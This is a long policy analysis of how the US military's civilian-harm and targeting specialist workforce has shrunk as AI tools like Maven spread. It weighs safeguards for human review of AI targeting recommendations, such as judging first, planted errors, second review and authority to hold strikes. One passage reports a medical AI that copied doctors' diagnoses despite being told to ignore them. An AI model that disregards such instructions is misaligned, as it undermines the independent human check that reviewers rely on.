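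The programme also had problems before the cuts. At least 14 organisations struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year to go.

Much of this work then stopped. In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. The steering committee had not met since December. Many CHMR staff left or moved to other work, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. One command said it had largely given up its CHMR staff and functions by March 2025. By the deadline, the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives.

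As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a formal decision on the proposals. A workforce can evidently break up while its future is undecided, because people look for other jobs and commands stop spending on something that may not last.

One loss that matters particularly for targeting is a shared database of civilian harm. It could have given estimators some of the feedback they lack, but it was not ready. DoD OIG describes it as on track for first use in October 2025 but also reports that people who tested it found it unusable.

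The Pentagon also never finished creating career tracks and skill identifiers for this work. A skill identifier is a code in a person's record that lets the military find everyone with a particular qualification. Without one, a headquarters that suddenly needs red-team analysts has no easy way to find those who have moved to other jobs, such as in a logistics office. DoD OIG wanted the codes so that the military could expand the programme quickly in a large war.

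### The department's reply

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure that the department complies with the law. He argued that the department already complies because it has appointed the senior official required by one law and still has full-time staff at the centre required by another. The inspector general replied that both laws also require specific work, such as investigating allegations and sharing lessons, and left the recommendation for a plan unresolved.

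The Joint Staff disputed several findings. It considered the first objective, establishing the steering committee, complete by December 2024. As far as DoD OIG could establish, the committee last met that same month.

Colby expected to finish reviewing the centre by the end of January 2026. In July, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026) that the review was overdue. They also asked how many full-time and part-time staff worked on CHMR in January 2025 and how many do now. They evidently lacked reliable totals, so the figures below come from several sources and are not fully consistent.

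### How many people are left

| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CHMR programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen when the Iran war began in February 2026, some of them part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 in January 2025 | 9 in September 2025, and still 9 in July 2026 |
| Central Command's CHMR team | 16 or 10, depending on the source | 1 |

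The programme total comes from Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation. The Department of War says the centre lost about two thirds of its staff, but a drop from 40 people to 9 is 78 percent. ProPublica put the centre's earlier staff at roughly 30, possibly because it left out contractors. Two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gave the July figure.

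Defense One puts Central Command's full staff at 16 and reports that the command said it needed at least nine to function. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, has referred to a team of ten. One of the ProPublica reporters told NPR (2026) that the command had lost all its people. The accounts may use different dates or definitions of the team, but all describe an almost total loss.

Some of the staff may return. In April 2026, Colby proposed a smaller programme with 70 full-time people, about 35 percent of the old total. The centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and every regional command could rebuild a team. The plan still awaited a decision in late August.

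### Did the cut staff make a difference?

Early in 2025, the new US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that losing the staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders' views carry particular weight because they are responsible for winning wars and had little to gain by disagreeing with him.

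The Army's civilian leadership disagreed, calling the programme redundant and recommending that Congress repeal the law behind it. The argument has some basis, because targeting cells already had lawyers, no-strike lists and certified estimators before CHMR existed, and adding more reviewers can make it less clear who is responsible for catching a mistake.

Nobody can settle this with data. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Pentagon to set goals and measures for the programme's effects. Some officials carrying out the programme had told the auditors they did not know what it was ultimately meant to achieve. The Pentagon, then under the Biden administration, rejected the recommendation. As a result, the programme's supporters could show Hegseth commanders' opinions but no figures for mistakes prevented.

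There is also some doubt about how much influence the staff had. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the centre until the Pentagon forced him out, told The Intercept that what remains has almost no influence on operations. A current official thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Their view that staff numbers alone would not have solved the problem is more telling because both criticise the cuts.

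### Expertise in software

As the centre shrank, it put some of its knowledge into software. Its staff designed a layer of information about civilians for Maven's shared map and loaded their guidance into an AI assistant. In a 2025 Army exercise, the assistant helped civil affairs staff, who deal with local populations, check information about the civilian environment in 97 percent less time.

This could protect civilians, because hurried staff are much more likely to do a check that takes two minutes. Three Army corps asked for improved versions. But the Department of War gives no figure for accuracy, so some of the time saved could come from less careful checking. The result also comes from an exercise, where staff don't have to deal with sudden changes such as residents fleeing a town overnight.

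The assistant depends on what the centre's experts knew when they built it. Someone has to correct it as wars change, and the centre now has nine people to do this and all its other work.

### The missing numbers on targeting specialists

Judging whether the military is keeping its targeting specialists would require at least the number of qualified people in each service, their years of experience, and how many leave each year. None of these figures seems to be public. The courses still run, but course lists don't show how many graduates stay in targeting or how many estimates they make afterwards.

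The most relevant official document may be DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a February 2026 advisory that also urges the department to adopt other targeting best practices. The advisory is classified, and DoD OIG has not released a redacted version. However, the CHMR evaluation reveals one of the problems, which is that the Joint Staff has not standardised how much confidence in the intelligence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. Two experienced analysts could therefore agree about the evidence on a fuel depot and still give their commanders different impressions of it.

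Experience is also unevenly spread. According to DoD OIG, most combatant commands have not carried out strikes recently, and their staff have less experience preventing civilian harm. A specialist who spent years at Central Command may be little help to another command that suddenly has to fight.

There is almost as little information about headquarters cuts. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found no Pentagon statement that it intends to use AI to shrink the armed forces overall, though the Service expects that some headquarters and support organisations could run with fewer people. Hegseth has announced a 20 percent cut in generals and admirals, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. That cut affects some of the people who approve strikes, but it doesn't show what is happening to the people who check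 the targets.

An armed force could lose its targeting expertise without shrinking, for example by replacing 50 target analysts with 50 data engineers. The Congressional Research Service expects AI to increase demand for people who understand data and software. A law passed for fiscal year 2022 requires the Pentagon to look for gaps in its AI skills, but no comparable law seems to require it to track the skills that AI may displace.

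### The case for smaller staffs

Advocates of smaller staffs have serious military reasons. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), by a scholar who is also an Army reserve officer, compares today's headquarters to Napoleon's. It argues that staffs have grown so large that coordinating them slows decisions and adds little, and that AI agents could take over routine work and let a smaller staff do more. A small command post is also harder for an enemy to find and destroy, so its specialists are more likely to survive to carry out their checks.

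Speed also matters, because an enemy brigade that refuels and moves on within an hour will escape a targeting process that takes 72 hours. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior leaders present AI as a way to improve decisions rather than replace human judgement.

If AI saves staff time, specialists might get to use more of their expertise. *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes staffs that spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. But specialists won't get that extra time if a headquarters uses the time saved to cut posts or process more targets.

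### How a shortage could stay hidden

CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces an essay that Emelia Probasco published in *Foreign Affairs* in August. Probasco works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and wrote the study behind the claim that 20 people using Maven could match a cell of 2,000. Her essay is about how AI could affect the military's decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon builds it into operations and training.

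Such a decline is especially likely if armed forces cut staff based on savings they expect from AI but haven't confirmed. A planner could use a comparison like 20 people against 2,000 to justify removing people whose contribution nobody had measured.

The damage might also take years to appear. Suppose an army has 200 targeting specialists who each serve for 20 years, so it recruits 10 a year and half of the 200 have more than ten years' experience. The army halves recruitment to 5 a year because it expects AI to do much of the work, then goes back to 10 after ten years. The number of specialists with more than ten years' experience stays at 100 during the cut, then falls to 50 over the next ten years, even though recruitment is back to normal.

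| Years after the cut | Total specialists | With more than ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 (recruitment restored) | 150 | 100 |
| 20 | 150 | 50 |
| 30 | 200 | 100 |

For the first ten years after the cut, the army has as many veterans as before, and it might reasonably conclude that the cut did no harm. The shortage is worst ten years after the army has fixed the cause. Real careers are less regular, and an army can bring back retired specialists or hire contractors, but it can't shorten the ten years that new specialists need to become veterans.

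This calculation counts only people, and leaves out any skills that recruits fail to acquire because software does the work.

AI has advanced so quickly that software might well improve enough in the meantime for the army to need only 50 veterans. An army that kept 100 would then have wasted money, but that mistake is easier to correct than keeping too few, because an army can cut surplus specialists within a year or two.

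### What the rules require

Two US laws affect civilian protection staff. Section 184 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the defense secretary to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and lists nine purposes for it, including training and keeping records of civilian harm. The Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that section in May 2025. A note to section 134 of the same title requires a policy on civilian casualties and a senior official to oversee compliance with that policy.

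Neither law seems to set a minimum number of staff, so Colby can argue that nine people satisfy the first. DoD OIG concluded more narrowly that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, because it lacks many of the people and tools it planned to use. Congress also provided $11.6 million intended for CHMR in fiscal year 2026, and the lawmakers asked in July how the Pentagon had used it.

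The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is stricter about human judgement but applies only to weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and it requires realistic testing and adequate training. It covers weapons with built-in software that identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them. Maven does much the same for a whole theatre of war, but it is a separate program that advises people and doesn't fire anything itself, so the directive's requirements appear not to apply to it.

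The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, comes closer. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that suit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and its training provision mainly concerns knowledge of the AI system, whereas the experiments with doctors gave more support to knowledge of the job itself. A state could train every analyst in AI, dismiss its most experienced targeting specialists, and still claim to have followed the provision.

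The Joint Chiefs' certification requirement is an older rule, and the one that applies most directly to targeting specialists. It sets a minimum standard for each person who estimates collateral damage, but does not specify how many of them a headquarters must have or how long they should stay in the job.

### Other armed forces

Other countries reveal even less about their staffing. In September 2026, a group of allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). The meeting indicates that allies remain interested, but not that they have kept enough specialists.

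Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country does more than the United States to minimise civilian harm. Airwars, which quotes his testimony, describes the Civilian Protection Monitor, a project whose analysts spent months reviewing hundreds of public documents on what several states do to minimise such harm. Policies can be compared this way, but comparing expertise would require figures on qualified staff, which neither Britain nor NATO as a whole appears to publish.

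Israel seems to have expanded its specialised targeting staff while adopting AI. It set up a directorate for producing targets in 2019, and Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had hundreds of officers and soldiers. He also said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with the new system it produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. That daily pace is 730 times the old rate, so even if Israel had ten times as many people on the work as before, each would have had to handle 73 times as many targets.

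## What would keep specialists' judgement effective?

Even a large staff of specialists can't check targets well if the pace leaves them only a few minutes for each one. Researchers, regulators and officers have proposed measures that might help, each mainly supporting one of the four conditions for effective human judgement: skill, information, time and authority. Some have worked well in trials with students, doctors or trainee teachers, but none seems to have been tested in a targeting cell in a published trial.

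| Measure | Condition it mainly serves | Evidence from outside targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the tool | Skill | Official guidance in aviation, but no agreed amount of practice |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Skill | Randomised trials with mixed results |
| Planting known errors | Skill, by measuring it | Routine use in airports |
| Explanations and displayed confidence | Information | Many experiments, mostly disappointing |
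| Independent second review | Information | Mainly argument |
| Limits on targets per reviewer | Time | Indirect: people reject less bad advice when hurried |
| Protected authority to stop a strike | Authority | Mainly argument |
| Junior posts that build skill | Skill in later years | Short experiments with learners |

### Regular work without the tool

Airlines face this problem too. Autopilots do most of the flying, and Casner's study suggested that pilots may lose the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US aviation regulator, urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary passenger flights, sometimes from take-off to landing. The captain decides when, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The guidance also says pilots should practise with different parts of the automation switched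 off.

The FAA wants regular tests that include surprises. Pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not reveal how they would cope with anything else.

A targeting cell could copy most of this. On a quiet day, an estimator would work from raw imagery, choose the population figures and calculate the casualties before opening the software's version. On another day, the cell would keep the software's labels but turn off the shared map. For recertification, an examiner would set an unfamiliar case, such as a town whose residents have stopped going to work. Estimators already have to recertify after 12 months without making an estimate, and that rule would have to count only unaided estimates.

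Practising on real cases carries risks. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European regulator EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying with passengers on board. It asks airlines to assess carefully when practice is safe and to monitor flight data for its effects. A targeting cell can manage the risk more easily because the commander doesn't have to use the practice estimate. Estimators could also practise on past strikes where investigators know who was in the building, which would give them feedback they rarely get now.

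How much practice people need is less clear. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, but this is an untested proposal. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them, so an army can't simply adopt a figure from aviation.

Staff may also avoid the practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents reported that many carriers discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights, and that pilots fear imprecise flying will show up in the airline's monitoring data. Less experienced pilots tend to practise least. Estimators would probably behave the same way if a poor practice estimate could hurt their chances of promotion.

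### Recording one's own judgement first

One measure is to have an estimator look at a site, such as a depot, and write down what it is and who is nearby before seeing the software's answer. This keeps the estimator in practice and gives them their own assessment to compare with the software's.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the idea on trainee teachers in China, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer and 60 percent lower odds of copying the advice completely. They did slightly worse with sound advice, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the trial couldn't rule out a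 real loss.

A trial with 70 US doctors gives less reason for specialists to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some doctors consulted an AI from the start and others only after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent and those who diagnosed first scored 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's view first did 8.9 points better.

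The two results are compatible because judging first helps most when bad advice is common. The medical AI was good, scoring at least as well alone as the doctors did with it, whereas Yan deliberately made half of the recommendations wrong. If, for example, judging first raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when the software is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the software is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the software is wrong more than about 12 percent of the time. An army that considers a wrongful strike much worse than a missed target should have its specialists judge first at lower error rates too.

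Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the doctors' diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48 percent of the time when it had been given them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not. A targeting cell would therefore have to withhold the estimator's answer from the software until the software had produced its own.

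The extra time was modest, at about one to one and a half minutes on a case of ten or eleven minutes. Annoyance may be a bigger problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the steps that best reduce over-reliance frustrating and cumbersome. A tired analyst can type anything to unlock the software's answer. Such steps also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

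*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) suggests a lighter version for targeting. The analyst would see the recommendation at once, but would see the software's confidence score only after recording a first judgement. Whoever authorises the strike would also write one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria now. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts that staff under pressure might come to treat both steps as a formality.

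### Planting known errors

Airports already test their security staff this way. Real bombs almost never turn up in luggage, so screeners could work for years without learning whether they would notice one. Software therefore adds stored images of weapons to X-rays of some real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

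In a targeting cell, a supervisor could add a few wrong recommendations to each week's files, such as a depot that the enemy brigade has left or a clinic that someone coded as a warehouse. The army would then know what share of such errors its reviewers catch. Reviewers would also encounter errors more often, which should help them stay alert. If objections to the planted errors went up the chain of command as usual, the test would show whether anyone acted on them, so it could expose a lack of time or authority as well as a lack of skill.

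Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing are not a reliable guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects.

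A planted error that gets through is harmless at an airport, but in a targeting system it could lead to a real strike. The software would have to remove each planted file before final approval, and a separate person would have to confirm the removal. The files must also look real, because reviewers who learn to spot fakes improve their test results without getting better at the job. The airport's screeners judged that about a third of the test images they rated were unrealistic in some way.

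A cell needs to plant many errors to measure accurately how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. If they catch 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71 to 87 percent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, and these teams could run such tests.

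### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation gives the reasons for a recommendation, and a confidence score gives the software's estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. Both are meant to inform reviewers, but the results are mostly disappointing. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

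Well-written reasons from an AI may reduce an expert's advantage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the online recruits 76 percent. When it added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Confidence scores worked somewhat better in *Engaging with AI* (2025). They helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, though people still tended to follow some wrong advice. But a score that was accurate in exercises may mislead once an enemy starts using decoys. Israeli personnel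 approved more of the software's proposed strikes when they were given more detail, and nobody knows whether the extra approvals were sound.

The most useful explanation is probably one that a reviewer can check in seconds, such as the date of the last image that showed soldiers at the depot. Talbert adds that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve it.

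Better explanations don't help with what the software leaves out. Talbert calls this the "triage trap", in which the screen shows a single best target and the commander never sees the alternatives. Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show competing interpretations and uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

### An independent second review

A second estimator can catch errors by assessing the same target without seeing the first one's answer. If each misses 20 percent of errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 4 percent. But two people who look at the same old image will often make the same mistake. If half of the errors each one misses are impossible to see because the image is out of date, together they miss about 11 percent. The second estimator should therefore have a different source or be asked to look for one.

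Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly objects to 4 percent of good targets, and either can delay a target, together they will delay almost 8 percent of those targets.

The case for second review in targeting rests on argument rather than trials. Talbert wants different people to locate a target and authorise the strike, which is already largely US practice in dynamic targeting, but concedes that this can strain manpower and cause delay. Heng argues that questioning groupthink becomes more important as governments use AI more. That would favour having the second reviewer argue against the target.

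### Limits on workload and authority to stop a strike

A limit on targets per reviewer is the only measure that directly gives reviewers more time for each target. The evidence for it is indirect. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, for example, a 30-second time limit made people worse at resisting bad advice. A single limit for all targets would be crude, because a tank in an open field needs much less checking than a depot beside a block of flats. A headquarters could assign more points to targets near civilians and limit the total points each reviewer handles per shift.

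Such a limit would mean fewer or slower strikes. Commanders would be most tempted to lift it at the start of a war, when the backlog is longest. The limit also would not ensure that reviewers use the time well, so a cell would still need to test whether they catch planted errors.

Certified specialists could have the authority to place a hold on a target. An objection from one of them would block a strike until a named senior officer had read it and either dropped the target or overruled the objection in writing. This is weaker than a veto and leaves the decision with the commander, who is legally responsible for it. The intelligence officer who telephoned colleagues before the Belgrade bombing had much less authority than this.

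When a specialist is wrong, a hold delays a strike that should go ahead, and troops under fire may not be able to wait, so commanders would need a way to override it quickly. Specialists also have to believe that using a hold won't harm their careers. Otherwise they may not dare to use one, as airline pilots' fear of monitoring data suggests.

### Junior posts that still build skill

All of these measures depend on a supply of people who have learned the work. Recent experiments suggest that newcomers can learn while using AI, if the tool leaves them enough to do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

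In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to discourage reliance on AI help among 704 people practising fractions. The first was feedback between exercises on how much help each person had requested and what that meant for their learning. It cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. The second was a reward of 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help and 1 point after seeing the full solution. It had no detectable effect.

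Assistance can also be designed to teach. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), 60 students learned parking and racing in a driving simulator. Students whose automated help took account of their learning improved their unaided driving up to seven times as much as those with standard help. They also had half as many collisions as people practising alone.

The software might show a new estimator which building needs attention but withhold its casualty figure. It could also report that the trainee had accepted its population figures unchanged in 45 of the last 50 cases. This would slow the trainee down and take up an experienced colleague's time. The experiments involved simple tasks and short practice periods, so they can't show whether the method would produce a good estimator after five years.

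### What the measures would cost a cell of six

A hypothetical collateral damage estimation (CDE) cell has four experienced estimators and two new ones. Each has 50 hours a week for estimates after meetings and handovers, so the cell has 300 hours. With software, an average estimate takes one hour, so the cell completes 300 estimates a week.

Suppose that everyone spends three hours a week working without the tool and half an hour on tests. The experienced staff spend ten hours in total supervising the new ones. Recording a judgement first adds 10 percent to the time each estimate takes, roughly as in the medical trial. One target in five gets a full second review, and a supervisor plants ten errors a week.

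| Use of the cell's time | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| First estimates with software, for 195 targets | 195 |
| Recording a judgement first | 20 |
| Second reviews of 39 targets | 43 |
| Unaided practice | 18 |
| Planted errors | 11 |
| Supervising new staff | 10 |
| Tests | 3 |
| Total | 300 |

The cell's output falls by about a third, from 300 targets to 195. Reviewing every target twice would reduce it to 117. The cell would need nine people instead of six to get back to 300 with the original mix.

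Unaided practice and tests take only 7 percent of the time. They are also the easiest to postpone in a crisis, because skill fades over months, whereas skipping a second review affects this week's targets. If every week becomes a crisis, practice and tests may be postponed indefinitely.

If an estimate took two hours before the software arrived, the cell used to complete 150 a week. With all of these measures in place, it could handle 195 targets a week, still 30 percent more than before. An army can use the time that AI saves for these safeguards, provided it hasn't already used that time to cut jobs or carry out more strikes.

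### A war with no time for checks

Retired general David Deptula doubts that such methods would suit a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that US forces might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He would not use collateral-damage tools to decide how to stop an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan. The most valuable targets, such as the commander of China's rocket forces, would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. A country that checked each ship while the fleet landed could lose the war, and many more people might die as a result.

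The arithmetic supports his view. At the hypothetical cell's pace, an armed force would need about 2,150 estimators to handle 10,000 targets a day. No armed force is likely to have that many, and few of those targets would be worth an hour's study.

But a warship at sea needs little collateral damage estimation. If 2 percent of the targets were near civilians and each of those got two full reviews, about 72 estimators could do the work. Deptula's other example, cutting lines of communication inside China, may need more estimation because railways and bridges often run through cities. These targets don't move, so specialists can check them in peacetime and look again for changes shortly before an attack. The school in Minab was that kind of target. Talbert makes a similar distinction, accepting machine speed for missile defence but not for deliberate strikes.

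### When review adds errors

AI may come to estimate civilian harm better than any specialist. If it does, specialists who overrule it will probably make the estimate worse, and civilians could die because an army insisted on human judgement.

Doctors already face a similar problem when they disagree with an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors first disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They were right 96 percent of the time when they then adopted its view, but only 32 percent of the time when they rejected it. Professors did better than junior doctors, but were still right in only 11 of 26 rejections. Telling reviewers to pay closer attention may not help for long. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it.

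If armed forces could show that software was this much better in war, they should stop letting specialists replace its estimates. At present they would struggle to show this, because they seldom learn exactly who was in a building they bombed, whereas the ear doctors' answers could be checked against a known diagnosis. To show that specialists were no longer needed, armed forces would have to keep the same records that would help specialists improve.

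A middle course would be to let specialists raise an estimate of civilian harm or hold a strike, but not lower the software's figure. Their mistakes would make the army miss some good targets but would not add to the danger for civilians. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to judge whether the harm was excessive.

### Experts as cover

A headquarters could keep its specialists but give them only a minute per target, and still tell Congress that certified experts had reviewed every strike. Talbert describes a person who only confirms the AI's output as "structurally present but functionally absent". Keeping specialists in this way might be worse than having none, because outsiders would stop asking questions.

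This is a serious objection to merely retaining specialists, and the best answer is to make their influence measurable. An army could record how many targets they questioned, how many of those it dropped, and how many planted errors made it through the whole chain. An army that won't keep such records shouldn't cite its specialists as a safeguard. If the records showed that specialists questioned 200 targets and commanders dropped none, an inspector would have good reason to investigate.

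Specialists without influence can still leave evidence that is useful for accountability. The analyst who noted the changes at Minab in 2019 did not save the school or help the people inside, but the note helps to establish that the military could have known.

### Redesigning the staff instead

Some officers and analysts would rather build a new kind of staff around AI than preserve the old one. Their best-known evidence is an Air Force trial near Nellis Air Force Base in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain produced "courses of action", or plans, for problems such as an air strike or the defence of a drifting ship, and so did AI tools from several teams. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute,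 and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Such planning is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operations.

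An earlier trial in the series was less one-sided. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software in that trial was about as accurate as people, although two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked.

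The 97 percent figure is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly from well-prepared data. The published results cover whether a plan would work, not how many civilians it would harm, so they are not evidence about collateral damage. The organisers also did not test experienced staff on familiar problems, which would have been a fairer comparison for anyone deciding whether to keep those staff.

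An article in War on the Rocks also argues for redesigning headquarters, using AI to shrink the part that produces information while largely sparing the people who coordinate it and answer for it. The smaller staff would be harder for the enemy to find and more experienced on average. The article proposes that the Pentagon test this at one headquarters first, because a small staff may not cope with the loss of a key person or a network. Pfaff would judge such a staff by whether its people and software together notice that the situation has changed and adapt to it, not by the software's accuracy alone.

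Redesign and retention both rely on experienced people to challenge the AI, but they differ over who does the routine jobs. A redesigned collateral damage estimation (CDE) cell might keep its four experienced estimators and cut the two new ones, whose work the software could do in minutes. The cell would lose little that year, but the next experienced estimators would have come from those two posts. A redesign that lasts therefore has to keep some junior staff doing work that a machine could do faster.
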